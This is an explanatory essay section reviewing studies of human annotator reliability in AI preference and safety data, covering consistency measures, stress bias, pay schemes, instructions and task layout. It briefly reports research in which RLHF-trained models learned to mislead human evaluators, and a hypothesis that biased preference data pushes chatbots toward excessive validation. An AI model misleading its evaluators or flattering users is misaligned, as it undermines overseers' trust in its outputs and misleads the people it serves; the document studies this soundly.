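Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure for their best-known result. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator, the team divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the expected variance of a random selection of that person's ratings. Suppose an annotator rates five requests about self-harm at 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90. The variance of these ratings is 62.5, and random sets of five from all her ratings have an average variance of 625. Her ratio is 0.1,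 which counts as very consistent. A ratio near 1 would mean the theme made no difference to how much her ratings varied.

The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points lower on average. The team simulated panels of five by repeatedly drawing annotators for each request and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority vote on 18.6% of requests. If a developer trained a safety filter on these labels, the choice of annotators would change what the filter learned to block.

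The result doesn't show that the filtered panels were right, because there was no independent verdict to compare them with. The filter also removed half of the annotators, more than a client would normally dismiss. In the appendix, 17 requests flip when only the more consistent half votes, but 11 also flip when only the less consistent half does. Panels of five vary by chance too. If 55% of all annotators consider a request harmful, two randomly drawn panels will reach different verdicts 48% of the time. Repeated draws average out some of this variation, but a comparison with a randomly chosen half of the annotators would show how many flips to expect from the smaller pool alone.

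The ratio may also favour strict annotators who make few distinctions. A careful annotator might rate a mild privacy question 10 and a plan to stalk someone 95, which produces a high variance within the privacy theme. Someone who rates every privacy request 90 looks far more consistent. Such a bias would explain part of the link between consistency and high harm ratings.

### Carelessness, unclear questions or real uncertainty

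Someone who gives the same exchange two different scores may have been careless, unsure, or faced with an unclear question. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases of this in PRISM. They judged that the person had no real opinion to report in 25 cases, had formed one on the spot in 14, and had misunderstood or misread the task in four. They attributed the last case to a real but unsettled view. These are the researchers' interpretations, made without asking the annotators.

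Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. But attention checks are usually easy, so an annotator can pass one and still rush a difficult item.

Unclear questions probably explain some cases. One annotator scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator expected from a chatbot, and guidelines on whether to reward neutrality might have brought the scores closer together. Such guidelines would help less with the reply to "Hello", where the problem may be the scale itself. If a reply is adequate and there is nothing to improve, both 50 and 100 are defensible scores.

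A client could test these explanations by giving annotators the same items again under different conditions. If the scores become more consistent when people have more time, haste was the likely cause. If they become more consistent after the client adds a definition, the question was unclear. If they still vary and the annotator can give a good reason for each score, the uncertainty is real, and the client should record something close to a tie instead of discarding the annotator's judgement.

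Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict inconsistency in PluriHarms from age, income, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics, and found almost no relationship. Their model didn't include deadlines, pay or time spent on each item, so working conditions could have caused the inconsistency, but there is no evidence in the study that they did. The researchers also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

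### Stress as a possible shared bias

Working conditions could also change what annotators like. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under sustained strain may come to prefer chatbot answers that offer immediate emotional support and unconditional validation. They present a mathematical argument and an audit plan, but no data from annotators.

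The calculation resembles the one in the length example. If a fraction f of judgements comes from people under strain, and strain raises the rate at which they prefer a certain kind of answer by δ, the share of all judgements favouring that kind of answer rises by f × δ. If strain affects 20% of judgements and shifts them by 15 percentage points, the overall share rises by three points. An even split becomes 53 to 47, a score gap of 0.12.

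Training can enlarge a small gap like this. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. In the idealised formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, training multiplies the odds of producing the favoured answer by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. A gap of 0.12 raises the odds by 13% when λ is 1 and more than triples them when λ is 0.1. Real training won't follow the formula exactly, so these figures only indicate how much the penalty matters.

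Annotators who work in the same office, on the same schedule and with the same distressing material might also shift together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. Such correlation makes the three-point shift harder to measure but not larger, and averaging would not remove the shift even if every annotator worked alone.

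The calculation shows what would follow if strain changed preferences, but it isn't evidence that strain does change them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the values for illustration, and they acknowledge that most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not preference comparisons.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list five predictions for others to test. The most direct is that annotators favour validating answers more as they see more disturbing content, but only companies hold the records that could confirm it. Other predictions concern finished models. For example, excessive validation should appear mainly in conversations about distress or loneliness and hardly at all in neutral ones. Outsiders can check this, but a company may have deliberately designed its chatbot to be warm in those conversations, as they acknowledge. Even a clear pattern would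 therefore be weak evidence about the annotators.

### Checking annotators and paying for care

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how a company could detect careless judgements and pay annotators to make fewer of them. In its model, an annotator judges some share of items carefully and answers the rest at random. In the example with 30% random clicks, the careful share is 70%.

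The usual check is to have an expert judge a sample of the same items, but experts and careful annotators often disagree on close comparisons. If each chooses the better answer 80% of the time, an annotator who is always careful agrees with the expert on 68% of items, while one who guesses on 30% of them agrees on about 63%. Telling these two annotators apart takes a large sample. Using four existing preference datasets, Liu and colleagues estimated that an expert would have to check 100 to 500 items per annotator on three of them, even under optimistic assumptions. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its comparisons were clear. For an annotator who makes 1,000 judgements a week, this could mean checking a few hundred every week, which is so much expert time that the company might do just as well to have experts do the annotation.

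Liu and colleagues propose showing annotators some items twice. If a careful annotator repeats her choice 95% of the time, one who guesses on 30% of items will repeat hers 81.5% of the time. That difference is more than twice as large as the one from the expert check, and repeating items doesn't penalize annotators for unusual but stable tastes.

A serious weakness of the method is that it can detect annotators who guess but not those who follow a bad rule, because it models carelessness as random choice. An annotator who always chooses the longer answer will repeat her choice every time and score 100%, higher than a careful colleague. A client would also need some expert checks, especially on pairs where the shorter answer is right.

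The second half of the work concerns pay. A client can offer a bonus to everyone who passes a threshold, such as 45 consistent answers out of 50, or raise pay gradually with every consistent answer. In theory, gradual pay is better, because a bonus gives people near the threshold a strong reason to improve but does little for those well above or below it. Four times as many checks would reduce the client's loss, relative to an ideal in which the client can observe care directly, to about a quarter of its original size under gradual pay, but only to a little under half under the bonus.

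Liu and colleagues did not test either scheme on annotators. Paying for consistency could also encourage annotators to follow a simple rule about length instead of judging medical answers carefully, because the rule is easier to apply the same way each time.

### Experiments on instructions and bonuses

The most direct evidence on pay and instructions comes from an image-labelling task. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, recruited 307 people on Prolific to decide whether 100 building entrances were accessible to wheelchair users. They randomly gave each person one of three sets of instructions. The detailed rules covered steps, kerbs up to two centimetres high, and ramps, which needed a handrail. The incomplete rules left out details such as the handrail. The vague standard said only that wheelchair users must be able to enter without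 another person's help. Half the annotators could also earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| Vague standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| Bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 |

Annotators with the incomplete rules were 76.8% accurate, hardly better than those with the vague standard. A client that writes down most of its rules may therefore gain little if it omits the ones that decide difficult cases. Of the annotators with the detailed rules, 56% said the instructions helped a lot, compared with 43% of those with the vague standard.

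The 10.7-point gap in accuracy partly measures whether annotators knew the client's definition, not just how well they looked at the pictures, because one of the researchers had labelled the correct answers according to the detailed rules. An annotator given the vague standard could sensibly call an entrance with a gentle ramp and no handrail accessible, and be marked wrong. The finding is still useful to a client, since clients want labels that follow their definition.

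The bonus made people spend 27% longer on each image but raised accuracy by only about two points. This doesn't show that pay is unimportant, because the experiment tested a bonus on top of fairly generous pay, with no time limit. The annotators received £4.50 for a task that took under five minutes on average, although the text about the bonus described the £4.50 as an hourly rate. The experiment can't show what happens when annotators earn little and lose the fee if they run over time. Extra effort also has limited value if the instructions lack the information annotators need to decide.

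Laux and colleagues measured labels only. They argue that better labels give developers better models, which is plausible, but they didn't train one.

### When the layout of a task reaches the model

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators on Prolific to five layouts of the same task, identifying offensive language and hate speech in tweets. Under each layout, three people judged each of 3,000 tweets. All annotators received a fixed hourly wage. The team then trained a separate BERT language model on the labels from each layout and repeated the training ten times.

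The last two columns of the table give balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets that have the label in question and its accuracy on tweets that don't, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
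| Separate screens, hateful first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Separate screens, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hateful, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hateful | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The layout changed the share of offensive labels by up to 7.4 percentage points and the share of hateful labels by up to 6.7. It had a smaller but still visible effect on the models. The one-screen layout produced the fewest offensive labels, and the model trained on them differed most from the others in its predictions about offensive language. Its agreement with the other four models ranged from 0.68 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the other four agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90.

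This is good evidence that the design of a task can affect a trained model, even when the tweets and the definitions stay the same. It doesn't show which layout is best, because the test labels came from the same five groups of annotators. A model with higher accuracy was better at predicting how those annotators would label a tweet, which may not be the same as recognising hate speech.

Annotators in the experiment who went through all the tweets twice, once for each question, used each label less often when its question came second. Offensive labels fell from 59.0% to 54.4%, and hateful labels from 33.5% to 31.8%. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have made the second-round labels poorer. But people may also have changed their standards after reading 50 tweets, and the study didn't vary the length of the session or the breaks.

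Other research on fatigue relies on stronger assumptions. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulates annotators whose mood varies over two working days and whose fatigue increases as they complete more items. The simulation can help researchers design a system that assigns work to rested people, but it can't show how much fatigue worsens people's judgments, because they set that effect in advance.

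The wording of a preference question can also affect what a model learns. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that steered people towards judging an agent's behaviour either by the total reward it collected or by how far it fell short of the best possible choices. When the wording matched the learning method's assumption about how people judge, the data led to near-optimal behaviour more often than data from a neutral question. This task is closer to RLHF than labelling tweets is, but it involves judging an agent's behaviour, not chatbot answers.

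There is less evidence about time limits. Evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had three to ten minutes per item. They wrongly approved more answers after a model had gone through RLHF, but the researchers didn't compare different time limits.

Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which noisier preference labels produced worse models for summarising and dialogue. But none of these experiments varied deadlines or unpaid overruns in preference comparisons and then measured the effect on the reward model. The IBM comparison of feedback loops changed pay and access to researchers together, so it can't separate their effects.

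### Asking annotators to predict the errors

A study could connect annotators' accounts with the data by asking annotators to predict which of their judgements are unreliable, then having experts check those judgements without seeing the predictions.

Suppose annotators judge 1,000 comparisons of chatbot answers under their usual deadline. After each one, they can flag the judgement as doubtful and choose a reason, such as too little time, not enough knowledge, unclear guidelines or an expectation that reviewers would prefer the other answer. An outside researcher keeps the flags, and the client agrees that they won't affect anyone's pay, because annotators would otherwise have good reason not to flag anything.

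Two experts then judge 200 flagged and 200 unflagged comparisons in random order. They have as much time as they need and access to sources, and they don't know what the annotators chose or flagged. If they can't agree after checking, the study records the comparison as uncertain and doesn't count the annotator's choice as an error.

In a hypothetical result, annotators flag 200 of the 1,000 comparisons, and the experts find that 45% of the flagged judgements and 15% of the unflagged ones are wrong. That would mean 90 errors among the flagged judgements and 120 among the other 800. By reviewing only the flagged fifth, the client would find 43% of the errors, compared with about 20% in a random fifth.

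The flags might only mark difficult topics, which anyone could recognise. To check this, the researcher can ask people who have never worked on the project to predict errors from the questions and answers alone. If annotators predict better, they know something about the work that isn't visible in the items. The researcher should also compare the flags with signals the client already has, such as response times, disagreement between annotators and changed answers on repeated items. Annotators' reports are most valuable where these signals look normal, for example when everyone quickly chose the longer answer because they expected reviewers to prefer it.

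Annotators won't flag mistakes they don't recognise. The US annotator who called the claim about ginkgo "completely false" would presumably have left that judgement unflagged. The experts' review of unflagged items would show how common such confident mistakes are. The experts could share the annotators' preference for long, tidy answers, so they should check individual claims before choosing an answer.

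The study could also include the test suggested for TELUS, in which a random half of the annotators get twice as much time at full pay. If the deadline causes errors, the improvement should be largest on the kinds of items the other group flags for lack of time. If the error rate hardly changes but annotators still flag many items for unclear guidelines, the client should rewrite the guidelines first.

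The last step is to train reward models on four versions of the data. The first would contain all the judgements, the second would leave out the flagged ones, and the third would leave out the same number at random, because reducing the amount of data can itself change a model. In the fourth, experts' judgements would replace the flagged ones. A thousand comparisons would probably be too few for this step, so the annotators would have to continue flagging on a larger set. The researcher would train several models on each version and test them all on separate expert-judged comparisons.

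If the flags predict errors but all four versions produce equally good reward models, annotators were right about which of their judgements to doubt, but those errors made little difference to the model. If replacing the flagged judgements improves the model and removing them doesn't, the difficult items were worth keeping, and the client should pay for enough time or expertise to judge them properly.
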